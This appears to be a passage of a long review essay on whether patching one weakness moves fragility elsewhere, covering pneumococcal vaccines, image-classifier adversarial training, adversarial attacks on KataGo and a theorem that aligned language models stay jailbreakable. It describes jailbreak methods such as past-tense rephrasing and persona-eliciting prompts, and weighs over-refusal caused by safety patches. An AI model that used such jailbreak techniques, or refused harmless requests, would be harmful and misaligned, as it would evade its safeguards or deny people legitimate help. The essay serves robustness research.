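Among children under 5, the targeted disease almost disappeared. Disease from other serotypes nearly tripled, but the overall rate still halved. The net benefit was much smaller at ages 50 to 64. In the second year, meningitis from all pneumococcal serotypes in that group was 59% above the rate Feikin and colleagues expected, and in the third year it was 36% above. By the seventh year, the estimate was too uncertain to show whether the rate was above or below the expected one. The programmes vaccinated children, and adults were affected through changes in what children passed on. A repair that helps a population overall can therefore leave some of its members worse off, and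 a single total would not show this.

The size of the replacement varied between countries. *Pneumococcal lineages associated with serotype replacement and antibiotic resistance* compares disease rates before vaccination with those after the introduction of PCV13, a vaccine that covers 13 serotypes. Disease from other serotypes rose 2.1-fold in Israel but did not rise significantly in South Africa or the United States. Overall disease fell to 42% of its earlier rate in Israel, 27% in South Africa and 8% in the United States. In Malawi, according to *Impact and effectiveness of 13-valent pneumococcal conjugate vaccine*, other serotypes caused a brief rise in total disease in 2015 and 2016, although the total remained low.

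Other serotypes spread because the vaccine removed their competitors. Assad, La and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the mechanisms of vaccine-induced serotype replacement in Streptococcus pneumoniae*, studied France from 2002 to 2023, using nasal samples from 12,144 young children with ear infections. The share of children carrying the bacterium stayed fairly stable as new serotypes replaced the old ones. The new serotypes caused less invasive disease overall, however, and its incidence fell by about 40%, from 4.8 to 2.86 cases per 100,000 children. Measuring carriage alone would therefore suggest that the problem had only shifted to other serotypes.

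Carriage data also help to distinguish a new weakness from greater exposure to an old one. Assad and colleagues estimated disease by multiplying how often children carried each serotype by a fixed measure of how readily it invades. The results matched the observed trends for the main groups of serotypes. *Optimal Serotype Compositions for Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccination under Serotype Replacement* similarly assumes, in its model of Finland, that each serotype causes the same amount of disease per carrier before and after vaccination. If that is right, the additional illness occurred because children encountered the other serotypes more often, not because vaccination had weakened their defences. Similarly, the attackers in the invented log of jailbreaks switched to a method that had always worked on the model.

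A further patch, in this case a newer vaccine, could also suppress a replacement serotype. Serotype 19A, which PCV7 did not cover, rose from 2.5 to 7.8 cases per 100,000 between 2000 and 2004, according to the review *Multi-Valent Protein Hybrid Pneumococcal Vaccines*. PCV13 covered it, and *Impacts of the 13-Valent Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccine in Children* describes a Danish study in which 19A then fell back towards its pre-PCV7 level. Other serotypes have since become more common, including 35B and, in France, 24F. The bacteria beneath the capsules often stayed the same. Assad and colleagues attribute 82% of the changes in carriage to families of bacteria that persisted while their serotypes changed.

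### Random failures and deliberate attacks on the Internet

The Internet is a standard example of a robust yet fragile system. Foresight Institute's *Error Tolerance and Attack Vulnerability* describes a *Nature* paper in which Albert, Jeong and Barabási found that the Internet tolerates errors well but is highly vulnerable to attack. The usual explanation is that a few hubs have a very large number of connections and most points have only a few, so a random failure will probably hit a minor point, whereas an attacker can target the hubs. Carlson and Doyle identify a different weakness. The network copes with the loss of a router but is extremely sensitive to bugs in its software.

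These findings compare the effects of different kinds of damage on the same network. They don't compare the network before and after a change that made it more robust to random failure, so they can't show whether such a change brings a net gain or loss. They still suggest that a system that survives thousands of random faults in testing could fail against an opponent who looks for its weakest point.

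### Are language models near such a limit?

To answer this, we need to know what limited resource a developer has to divide when patching a model. Training time and model size are limited, but a developer can increase both, and later models often have more of each. A filter outside the model can add protection without using the model's capacity. None of these is a fixed budget like the 3 units in the example.

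Tolerance for over-refusal is a better candidate. Suppose a developer will accept wrongly refusing 1% of harmless requests, and the current filters already use the whole allowance. A new filter that wrongly refuses another 0.2% would force the developer to relax an old one, and the attacks the old filter stopped might start working again. Patches can increase over-refusal, as Anthropic's patch for Fable 5 did when it flagged more harmless coding requests. But a more accurate filter could block the same attacks with fewer mistakes, so the developer would have to give up old protection only if the filters could not be made more accurate.

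Many known jailbreaks seem to be flaws that developers could fix without weakening protection elsewhere. If a model refuses a dangerous request in the present tense but answers it in the past tense, the gap doesn't seem to help any other defence. Closing it might lead the model to refuse some legitimate questions, such as a historian's question about how people made weapons. But a model that could tell those questions apart from requests for instructions would be better at both refusing dangerous requests and answering legitimate ones.

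Kitano's argument also suggests a test of whether a model is at its limit. If a developer finds a patch that makes one attack less successful without making any other more successful or increasing over-refusal, the model was not at its limit on those measures. Failing to find such a patch would be much weaker evidence that the model was at its limit, because the developer might have used a poor method. Nobody can calculate the best possible combination of safety and usefulness for a model of a given size, so the model's distance from the limit is unknown.

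If a system has room to improve, a patch need not make it more fragile to other shocks, but a particular patch still might. A forest planner can see every firebreak and choose to leave it in place, whereas a developer who fine-tunes a model can't see all of its defences and may accidentally weaken an old one, even when the model has plenty of capacity to keep both the old defence and the new one.

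## Does hardening an image classifier against one perturbation weaken it against others?

Accidental damage of this kind is easier to measure in image classifiers, programs that assign a photograph to a category such as "frog" or "truck", because every test image has a correct label and testers can set the strength of an attack exactly. Hardening a classifier against one kind of alteration has weakened it against some others, strengthened it against some and had no effect on the rest. The outcome depends largely on how varied the training is.

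### Ways of altering an image

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered so that a classifier mislabels it, although a person would still label it correctly. Researchers call the alteration a perturbation and define each type by what the attacker may change. An L∞ attack may change every colour value, but only slightly, often by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. An L1 attack limits the total size of the changes, so it can alter a few pixels heavily and leave the rest alone. An L2 attack limits the square root of the sum of squared changes and falls between the two. Other attacks rotate the image, bend it smoothly or shift its colours. In each case, the attacker searches for the most damaging change within the limit. Common corruptions, such as fog, blur and camera noise, involve no attacker.

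Accuracy against an attack is the share of attacked test images that the classifier labels correctly. The standard way to raise it is adversarial training, which means training the classifier on attacked images. *NAPPure* (2025) notes that this works less well against types of attack that were absent from training, so developers have to retrain whenever a new type appears. That alone would be residual fragility. Evidence of displaced fragility would have to show that accuracy against the other types fell after the training.

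### Fine noise and fog

The best-known case is in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019). Fine detail in an image has a high frequency, and gradual changes across the whole picture have a low one. The researchers added a striped pattern of a single frequency to 1,000 test images, always at the same strength, and recorded how often a classifier made mistakes. They repeated this for every frequency to map the classifier's sensitivity.

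Researchers compared three classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. One was trained normally, one with random noise added to the images (noise augmentation), and one with adversarial training. The normally trained classifier was highly sensitive to perturbations at all but the lowest frequencies. Both hardened classifiers were far more robust at high frequencies but less robust at the lowest ones. When the researchers confined random noise to the very lowest frequencies, the normally trained classifier made fewer than half as many errors as either of the others.

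The same pattern appeared with common corruptions. The table also includes AutoAugment, a learned mixture of many image transformations.

| Accuracy (%) | Normal training | Noise augmentation | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise (fine grain) | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 76.2 |
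| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 86.1 |

Noise augmentation reduced errors on shot noise from about 32% to 8% but increased errors on fog from 10% to 28%. The rise in fog errors is displaced fragility, although the comparison is between separately trained classifiers rather than one classifier before and after a patch. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, noise augmentation similarly raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 69.6% and lowered accuracy on fog from 57.2% to 47.4%.

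Yin and colleagues argue that noise spoils fine detail, so a classifier trained on noisy images comes to rely on coarse patterns, which fog and low contrast disturb. Successful attacks on the normally trained classifier contained a lot of high-frequency change, but after adversarial training, successful attacks were concentrated at lower frequencies.

This is the closest measured parallel to the waterbed effect, because the gains and losses fall at opposite ends of a literal frequency scale. But frequency doesn't fully explain the losses. The researchers also trained a classifier on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. It became more robust to low-frequency patterns, as they expected, but its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that so much of the information in photographs is at low frequencies that a classifier can't easily learn to ignore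 changes there.

More varied training avoided most of the harm. AutoAugment improved accuracy on 14 of the 15 corruptions, even though the researchers had removed its brightness and contrast changes to keep the test fair. In another experiment, they trained on all but one corruption and tested on the one left out. Accuracy was higher than with normal training for 12 of the 13 corruptions they could test this way. Some of these closely resembled corruptions in the training set, as shot noise resembles speckle noise, so transfer is unsurprising. But accuracy also rose on contrast, from 82.3% to 90.2%, and slightly on fog, from 90.0% to 90.6%.

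AutoAugment still made the classifier less robust at some frequencies. This loss was visible in the frequency map but mostly not in the corruption tests. Yin and colleagues advise researchers to search actively for new blind spots that their own methods create.

Later experiments suggest that the harm to accuracy on fog and contrast depends on how developers add the noise. In *FastDINOv2*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) put noise on one randomly chosen square of each training image instead of the whole image. Accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 21.7% to 48.7%, and accuracy on fog and contrast also rose, by about two percentage points each. Accuracy fell on five of the 19 corruptions, by no more than two points each. Their system also differed in learning from unlabelled images, so the smaller area of noise may not be the only reason for the different result.

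Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, found that hardening a classifier against either blur or noise had little effect on its accuracy on the other. They fine-tuned an already trained classifier on 10,000 corrupted images, which is closer to patching than training from scratch is. Fine-tuning on the most heavily blurred images raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%, but accuracy on noisy images hardly changed. Fine-tuning on noise likewise made almost no difference to accuracy on blurred images, so the weakness that remained was there before the fine-tuning.

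### When two kinds of robustness exclude each other

Better training might have avoided the harm in all of these experiments. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) constructed a case where no training could avoid it. They call two types of perturbation mutually exclusive if no classifier can do better than guessing on average across the two.

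Their example is a task of guessing a label that is either +1 or −1. For illustration, one strong feature might equal the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise, while each of 10,000 weak features is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted by 0.02 towards the label. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the sign of their sum matches the label about 98% of the time.

An L∞ attack that may change every number by 0.04 can reverse the shift in all the weak features at once. Their sum then gives the right answer only about 2% of the time, but 0.04 is far too little to change the sign of the strong feature. An L1 attack with a total budget of 2 can turn the strong feature from +1 into −1, but it would move the sum of the weak features only from about 200 to 198. A classifier that uses the strong feature therefore resists the L∞ attack but not the L1 attack, and the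 reverse is true of a classifier that uses the sum.

Combining the features doesn't help. After the L∞ attack, an input whose label is +1 usually has a strong feature of +1 and weak features that tend towards −1. After the L1 attack, an input whose label is −1 has exactly the same distribution of features. Any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other, so the error rates against the two attacks must add up to at least 100%. A classifier that always answered +1 would match that minimum, with an error rate of 50% against each attack.

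However, the limit depends on how strong the attacks are. If the L1 budget were 0.9 instead of 2, the attacker could not change the sign of the strong feature, and a classifier that used only that feature would be right 95% of the time against both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh also point out that their distribution is much simpler than real data, so their result does not necessarily mean that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice.

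On real photographs, the conflict was much milder. A normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier scored 0% against both L∞ and L1 attacks. Training against L1 attacks alone raised its accuracy against L∞ attacks to 53.4%. Training against both types gave 61.1% accuracy when the attacker could choose the more damaging type for each image. This classifier could have reached 66.2% if it had matched the best classifier trained against a single type on each attack. Across the experiments, covering several types usually lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

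That loss of accuracy is relative to specialists, each trained against one type of attack. Accuracy against both types rose relative to the undefended classifier. A patch displaces fragility only if it makes something worse, but "trade-off" can also mean that the patch improved everything by less than a specialist would have.

Tramèr and Boneh also tried mixed attacks, which combine a small rotation with a small amount of L∞ noise. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained against both types was 65.7% accurate when the attacker had to choose one type for each image, but 56.0% accurate when the attacker could mix them. For handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. Testing each type separately would have missed this weakness, much as Recht's engineer missed errors that mixed several control loops.

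*TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) gives a more general reason why some types of perturbation conflict. To tell categories apart, a classifier has to respond to certain changes in an image. If some of those useful changes are partly changes of colour, and developers train the classifier to ignore colour, it has to respond more strongly to the useful information that remains. That stronger response can make it more vulnerable to pixel noise. In the simplest geometric case, if the useful change is at 30 degrees to the colour changes, removing its colour component leaves it half as long, so the minimum sensitivity to pixel noise doubles.

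The argument concerns the lowest sensitivity a classifier could have to small perturbations. A classifier above that minimum can still improve against both kinds of attack, as Kitano argued about biological systems. On the 100-category CIFAR-100 dataset, one existing method scored 25.5% against an L∞ attack and 2.9% against a colour attack, while another scored 4.7% and 30.3%. Xie and colleagues' system, which predicts the kind of attack and sends the image to a part of the network trained for it, scored 13.6% and 37.4%. Its L∞ score was well below the best, but its two scores added up to far more than those of either older method.

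### Why the strength of an attack matters

Comparing classifiers at a single perturbation strength can miss cases where hardening against one perturbation weakens or strengthens them against others. So Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, tested 32 attacks of five types, each at several strengths, on classifiers for 100 ImageNet categories.

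Training against strong elastic deformations, which bend the image, generally raised accuracy against those deformations and lowered it against all the other attacks. This effect appeared only with larger deformations, so a test limited to mild ones would not have shown it.

Training against L2 attacks gave slightly lower accuracy against L∞ attacks than L∞ training did, but higher accuracy against every other type, including elastic deformation. Developers had widely used L∞ training, so their choice may have left classifiers more vulnerable than necessary.

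### Patching one attack after another

Most of these studies train a classifier once. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) instead simulate a developer who learns of new attacks over time. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against L2 attacks, then fine-tuned it in turn against spatial attacks (which move pixels slightly), L∞ attacks and colour attacks. This table gives its accuracy when each round of fine-tuning used only the newest attack.

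| Latest training | L2 (%) | Spatial (%) | L∞ (%) | Colour (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 69.7 | 2.1 | 28.4 | 44.9 | 36.3 |
| Spatial | 45.5 | 54.5 | 6.1 | 42.0 | 37.0 |
| L∞ | 70.5 | 11.2 | 41.6 | 63.5 | 46.7 |
| Colour | 66.5 | 3.9 | 29.6 | 69.0 | 42.3 |

The spatial patch worked, but the classifier lost 24 points against L2 attacks and 22 against L∞ attacks. The L∞ patch then undid most of the spatial patch's gain, and almost none of it remained after the colour patch. Such losses occur when Majumdar and Chavan's retention condition fails.

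Mixing old attacks into the training prevented most of these losses. In one version, the developer trained on whichever known attack did the most damage to each image. The L∞ patch then lowered accuracy against spatial attacks by only two points, and the colour patch did not lower accuracy against any of the four types. The final average was 57.7%.

That approach covers only attacks the developer already knows. When the developer patched against spatial attacks, accuracy against L∞ attacks, which had not yet appeared in training, fell from 28.4% to 12.5%, even though the patch also included L2 attacks. Accuracy against colour attacks, which were also absent from training, rose from 44.9% to 49.0%. A developer who tested only the known attacks would have missed both the lower accuracy against L∞ attacks and the higher accuracy against colour attacks.

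Much of the protection the patch removed came from the original L2 training, and a patch can remove such protection without the developer ever knowing the system had it. Tramèr and Boneh's undefended classifier scored 0% against an L∞ attack half as strong, so 12.5% is probably still better than having no defence.

### Protection against attacks nobody has trained on

Dai and colleagues reduced these losses with regularisation, an extra training penalty that grows with how far an attack can move the classifier's output scores from those for the unaltered image. They reason that if neither of two attacks can move the scores far, the classifier can't do much worse against one than against the other.

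With the penalty, the classifier trained only on L2 attacks scored 48.2% against spatial attacks instead of 2.1%. Its accuracy on unaltered images fell by less than two points. When the developer then patched it using only spatial attacks, its accuracy against L2 attacks fell by 7.6 points, compared with 24 points without the penalty. Accuracy against L∞ attacks still fell from 34.0% to 21.4%, and it fell in all five versions of the spatial patch. The penalty therefore reduced the displacement but did not prevent it.

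*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) presents an earlier version of the idea. Its penalty depends on the largest difference in output between any two permitted alterations of the same image. For a classifier trained on L2 attacks, the penalty raised accuracy against spatial attacks from 0.8% to 34.4%, and accuracy when the attacker could choose from all the types tested from 0.3% to 11.8%. For a classifier trained on L∞ attacks, it raised accuracy against an attacker with the same choice from 2.5% to 12.6%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 82.8% to 72.9%.

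The 2022 paper also proves that the extra loss from a new attack is at most a constant times how far that attack can move the features the classifier computes from an image. Developers can measure this movement only for attacks they know, so the bound is useful only if little movement under known attacks also implies little under new ones. The paper proves such a link for simple linear features and certain attacks, but whether one exists for neural networks is unclear. The bound can also be loose. Even so, the experiments show that developers can improve robustness to an attack without having any examples of it.

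### Do the gains and losses cancel?

*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes trade-offs between types of robustness as inherent. That is true of the toy distribution, and the losses on fog and against L∞ attacks show that displacement also happens with real images. For the total to be conserved, the losses would also have to equal the gains, and whether they do again depends on the weighting.

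Yin and colleagues' figures for 15 corruptions can be summarized in three ways. The simplest is the average error rate. The corruption benchmark's usual score divides the error on each corruption by the normally trained classifier's error on the same corruption, then averages these ratios. The last column adds up the natural logarithms of the same ratios, as Bode's integral adds up the logarithm of sensitivity.

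| Training | Average error (%) | Average error ratio | Sum of log ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 22.7 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Noise augmentation | 17.1 | 0.98 | −4.2 |
| Adversarial training | 19.1 | 1.08 | −1.0 |

Noise augmentation seems to have shifted fragility from some corruptions to others while leaving the total almost unchanged, judging by its average error ratio of 0.98. The other two measures show a clear improvement. Adversarial training reduced the average error but raised the average ratio, because the ratio gives a lot of weight to corruptions that the normally trained classifier handled well. For example, adversarial training raised the error rate on brightened images from 5% to 13%, a ratio of more than 2.5.

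The average ratio, by which noise augmentation seemed to conserve fragility, varies across training methods, and AutoAugment's was 0.64. Average accuracy against four attacks also varied across the sequence of patches. The spatial patch barely changed it, from 36.3% to 37.0%, but the next patch raised it to 46.7%.

Tramèr and Boneh's toy example comes closest to a conservation law, because the two error rates always add up to at least 100%. The total can be higher, though, and this minimum disappears if the L1 attack is weak enough. Real classifiers may have their own limits, but none of these experiments found a total that stayed fixed as the training changed.

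## Did repeated patching make Go programs safe from new attacks?

The image experiments tested a fixed list of attack types, so they could miss weaknesses outside it. Researchers studying the board game Go instead trained attack programs to find any way to beat each patched Go program, then tried the new attacks on older versions. The patches stopped nearly every attack they targeted, but new attackers kept winning, mostly by exploiting weaknesses that probably existed before the patches.

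### Why Go should be easy to defend

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learns mainly by playing against itself. It uses a neural network to judge positions and suggest moves, and it searches through possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, each of which explores roughly one more position. KataGo's December 2023 version could play better than any human with only 64 visits per move. The top-ranked player Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026, as 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, but he had a two-stone head start. That is worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

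Tseng, McLean and colleagues chose Go for *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) because it seemed to favour the defender. The programs are far stronger than people, and an attacker can only make legal moves. Playing well also doesn't fundamentally conflict with resisting attacks, since an attack is another way of playing.

KataGo also had a known weakness to repair. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker that won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move and 72% when it used ten million. Its cyclic attack gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones. The attacker then surrounds and captures the ring, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe. Amateurs can avoid the trap by capturing the small group first, and they beat the attacker because it otherwise plays badly.

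The ring itself seems to cause the mistake. Tseng and colleagues tested a program that gave White a 79.9% chance of winning a position that Black should win. Changing one stone to break the ring reduced this to 1.7%. KataGo's developer describes the same effect across many positions in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*.

### Training on positions from the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's training began to include practice games that started from positions based on the cyclic attack. These made up 0.08% of its practice games at first, and later a few tenths of a per cent. By May 2023, the patched program beat the original attacker in 94.1% of games even when the patched program played without search, according to the project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Later versions never lost to that attacker.

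Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against the patched program. An attacker could get the KataGo network's evaluation of any position but could not see its weights. It learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, which searched more deeply as the attacker improved. Retraining the original attacker in this way raised its win rate from 0% to 92%, with 8% of the computing power used for the defence. The new attack was only a slight variation on the old one.

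Another attacker found a different weakness in the December 2023 version. In this "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, then needs to capture one back but can't because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. As a result, the attacker's seemingly dead group survives. The attack won 91% of games when KataGo searched with 512 visits, but it worked much less well when KataGo searched further.

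In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and a newer cyclic attack to the training. By May, the gift attacker's win rate at 512 visits had fallen to 0%, and the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues trained another cyclic attacker, which made a larger, longer ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

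KataGo's developer had used very few attack positions, so more intensive training might have worked better. Tseng and colleagues started with the unpatched 2022 program and ran nine rounds of training. In each round, the program played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then trained the attacker to beat the new version.

With at least 16 visits, each version usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all earlier attackers. But at 4,096 visits, the final program still lost 59% of games to the ninth attacker, which it had not trained against.

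That attacker had the advantage of developing alongside the defence. To test the final program against an attacker without this history, the researchers trained a new one from an early version of the original attacker, which had not yet discovered the cyclic attack. The new attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the defender's computing power. It also learned a cyclic attack, in which it left many of its own stones open to capture. The program could have saved its ring by capturing one of these stones, but it defended a link in the ring instead and lost the whole group.

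### Changing the network

A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* suspected that KataGo was vulnerable because it used a convolutional network. Such a network combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, so it might struggle to recognise a large ring. If so, the commenter argued, training would just move the vulnerability around, "like squeezing a balloon".

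Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a program with a vision transformer, a network that can directly relate distant parts of the board. The program reached the level of top human players, but a retrained cyclic attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original attacker won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. The transformer became vulnerable early in its self-play and showed no sign of recovering as it grew stronger. Nobody had patched it against the attack, so ordinary training was enough to produce the weakness.

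Combining the two designs may help. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used 24 games from the original cyclic attack and found an attack probability of 70.44% for a purely convolutional network and 23.91% for a mixed one. But these were fixed games, and KataGo's first patch had also done well against the original attacker before a retrained attacker beat it.

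KataGo has since released transformer networks of its own. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* describes them as significantly stronger, with fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Neither that announcement nor the KataGo training project's update log, which runs to April 2026, reports a test against newly trained attackers. In August 2026, the eight-time world champion Ke Jie said that people could still beat the best programs by deliberately playing foolish, chaotic moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. The report, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), gives no test results or program version, so it is weak evidence about the current networks.

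### Did the patches create the weaknesses?

Tseng and colleagues played every attacker from the nine rounds against every version of the program. An attacker that could beat one version could also beat all the earlier ones. If patching had moved the weakness from one place to another, older versions should have resisted the newer attacks. The ninth attacker beat every version, including the unpatched original, even at 4,096 visits, so the weakness it exploited was residual, meaning it existed before the first of the nine patches.

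Tseng and colleagues conclude that the attacks themselves transfer well to earlier programs. The ninth attacker might have kept some skills that its predecessors learned against older versions, but each round of attack training was long enough to replace all the games from the previous round, so the attacker was no longer practising against those versions.

KataGo's developer gives a plausible explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. Fights involving rings can differ in the size of the ring and the state of the group inside it, among other things. They are rare in self-play, so the network has flaws in many of them. An attacker finds one or two of these flaws and has little reason to look for more. After a patch repairs them, the next attacker finds others that existed before the patch.

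The cyclic attack was also discovered after a patch, but the patch did not create the weakness it exploits. Wang and colleagues' first attacker had tricked KataGo into passing at a bad moment, which ended the game. The researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it still had legal moves outside its territory, and a new attacker then discovered the cyclic attack. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that this new attacker also won 97.3% of games against KataGo without the rule.

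Wang and colleagues describe a separate vulnerability that the rule introduced, so even this simple patch moved some fragility elsewhere. In the later experiments, a similar restriction on passing also backfired. One attacker, playing Black, began by passing. The program could have won immediately by passing too, because White receives extra points for moving second, but one of KataGo's settings prevented it. With that setting turned off, the attack no longer worked when the attacker played Black.

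The gift attack is harder to classify because it is unclear whether later training created the weakness it exploits. The attack won no games against the unpatched 2022 program, even when that program used only four visits, which suggests that the weakness came later. But the two programs also had different network designs and amounts of training, and an attacker can become so specialised that it fails against a program with the same flaw. In a reply to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, an experienced player explains that Go programs misjudge the same final positions but may choose different moves on the way there. An attacker that relies on one program's move choices may therefore never lead another program into those positions.

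KataGo's developer avoided this problem by testing the older networks on the trap itself, and found that they also misjudged positions from the gift attack. Tseng and colleagues do not say how old those networks were, so the networks may not predate the first patch. But the developer's explanation for the flaw doesn't involve cyclic training. The network seems to ignore the rule against repetition because the rule almost never matters and the same shape is often harmless in ordinary games. The gift weakness was probably residual too, but the evidence for this is much weaker than for the cyclic attacks.

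At 65,536 visits, the attacker with the long ring won 56% of games against the May 2024 version it had trained on and 35% against the December 2023 version. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, copied the attack by hand and beat the December version at 4,096 visits on the third attempt. The weakness therefore existed before the February patch. The patch may have made it worse, or the attacker may have won more often against the May version because it had learned that version's patterns of play.

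### What the patches achieved

The patched programs still lost many games, but the attacks were less reliable than before. This table shows how often a cyclic attacker trained against each program won.

| Program | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits (%) | Attacker's win rate with more search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpatched, 2022 | 97 | 72 (10 million visits) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65 | 27 (65,536 visits) |
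| KataGo, May 2024 | 75 | 56 (65,536 visits) |
| After nine rounds of patching | 59 | 42 (65,536 visits) |

The patches also gave some protection against an attacker that the nine rounds had not included. Tseng and colleagues had trained this attacker against KataGo's December 2023 version. The unpatched program was the most vulnerable to it, each of the first four patches improved the defence, and the attacker won only 5% of games against the final program.

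The attacker that started afresh won much less often when the final program searched more. Its win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096, and further training helped little. Another new attacker's win rate fell from 91% to 5% over the same range. With less search, there was little sign that the patches increased the compute needed for a successful attack. The first attacker won over 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), less than the original attacker had needed to learn to beat the unpatched program.

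Low win rates can also result from bad luck in training the attacker. The ninth attacker won 42% of games against the same final program at 65,536 visits, so a strong attack existed that the two new attackers had failed to find. One of Tseng and colleagues' measures of robustness is the least computing power needed to train a successful attacker. Any successful attack puts an upper limit on that amount, but a failed attack doesn't rule out a successful one that needs less computing power.

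How the compute used for attack and defence compares depends heavily on what counts as defence. The new attacker that won 81% of games took 1,401 GPU-days, or about 5% of the 28,296 used to produce the final program. But 21,681 of that total went into training the original KataGo network, before any of the nine patches. The nine rounds of defensive training took only 282 GPU-days, while training the nine attackers took 5,114. Repairing a known weakness thus took much less compute than finding the next one, but the defender had to keep finding weaknesses because an attacker needed only one that still worked.

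The patches also made the program slightly weaker at ordinary Go. With 4,096 visits each, the unpatched version won 66% of games against the final patched version, although both were still far stronger than any human.

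## Is there a proof that an aligned language model must remain breakable?

The Go researchers' search for attacks could show that a particular program was breakable, but not that it would stay breakable after every possible repair. Several theorems try to settle this for language models by proving that, under certain assumptions, a successful jailbreak exists however much a developer trains the model. This conclusion is much weaker than conserved fragility, because a model can become safer on every input and still have a prompt that breaks it.

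### A model as a mixture of personas

A language model learns from text by many kinds of writers, some polite and some abusive. On one view, it can continue a text as any of them would, and the prompt determines which one it imitates. This would explain why role-play jailbreaks can work. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) formalize this persona argument mathematically. They draw on Jacob Andreas's description of language models as containing distinct agents, and on Cleo Nardo's essay on the "Waluigi effect", which treats a model as a superposition of personas.

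Their framework gives every sentence a score from −1 to +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness. It then writes the probability P that the model assigns to any text as a weighted sum of two parts:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is an ill-behaved part and P₊ a well-behaved one. The weight α is the share of P₋ before anyone enters a prompt, and alignment training is supposed to make α small.

A second quantity, β, measures how easily one can tell the two parts apart. It is a lower bound on the natural logarithm of a sentence's probability under P₋ divided by its probability under P₊, averaged over the sentences that the ill-behaved part might write next. The average must exceed β however long the text already is. If β is 5, a typical such sentence is at least 148 times as probable under P₋ as under P₊. Finally, the ill-behaved part's average score must stay at or below some negative number γ after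 every possible prompt.

### How a prompt brings out the ill-behaved part

Wolf and colleagues prove that if α is above zero, some prompt will bring the model's average score below γ + ε, where ε is any small margin. The prompt needs no more than this number of sentences:

(1/β)(ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4)

The proof uses the prompt as evidence about which part is generating the text. By Bayes' rule, the odds of P₋ against P₊ after a prompt s are the original odds, α/(1 − α), multiplied by P₋(s)/P₊(s). For prompts of n sentences drawn from the ill-behaved part, ln(P₋(s)/P₊(s)) averages more than nβ, so it exceeds nβ for at least one such prompt. After that prompt, the model's average score differs from that of the ill-behaved part by at most 2(1 − α)/α × P₊(s)/P₋(s). This difference is below ε if P₊(s)/P₋(s) is at most αε/4, which takes ln(4/αε)/β sentences, the formula above.

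For Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that ln 1/α lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. Suppose ε is 0.1 and β is 5. If ln 1/α is 18, α is about one in 66 million and the guaranteed length is 4.3 sentences. If alignment raises ln 1/α to 30, α becomes about 160,000 times smaller, but the guaranteed length rises only to 6.7 sentences. If β also rises to 20, the length falls to 1.7 sentences.

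This table shows how the weight of the ill-behaved part changes if each sentence of the prompt multiplies the odds by exactly e^β.

| Sentences in prompt | Weight (%) before training: ln 1/α = 18, β = 5 | After training that lowers only α: ln 1/α = 30, β = 5 | After training that also raises β: ln 1/α = 30, β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.03 | under 0.001 | over 99.9 |
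| 3 | 4.7 | under 0.001 | over 99.9 |
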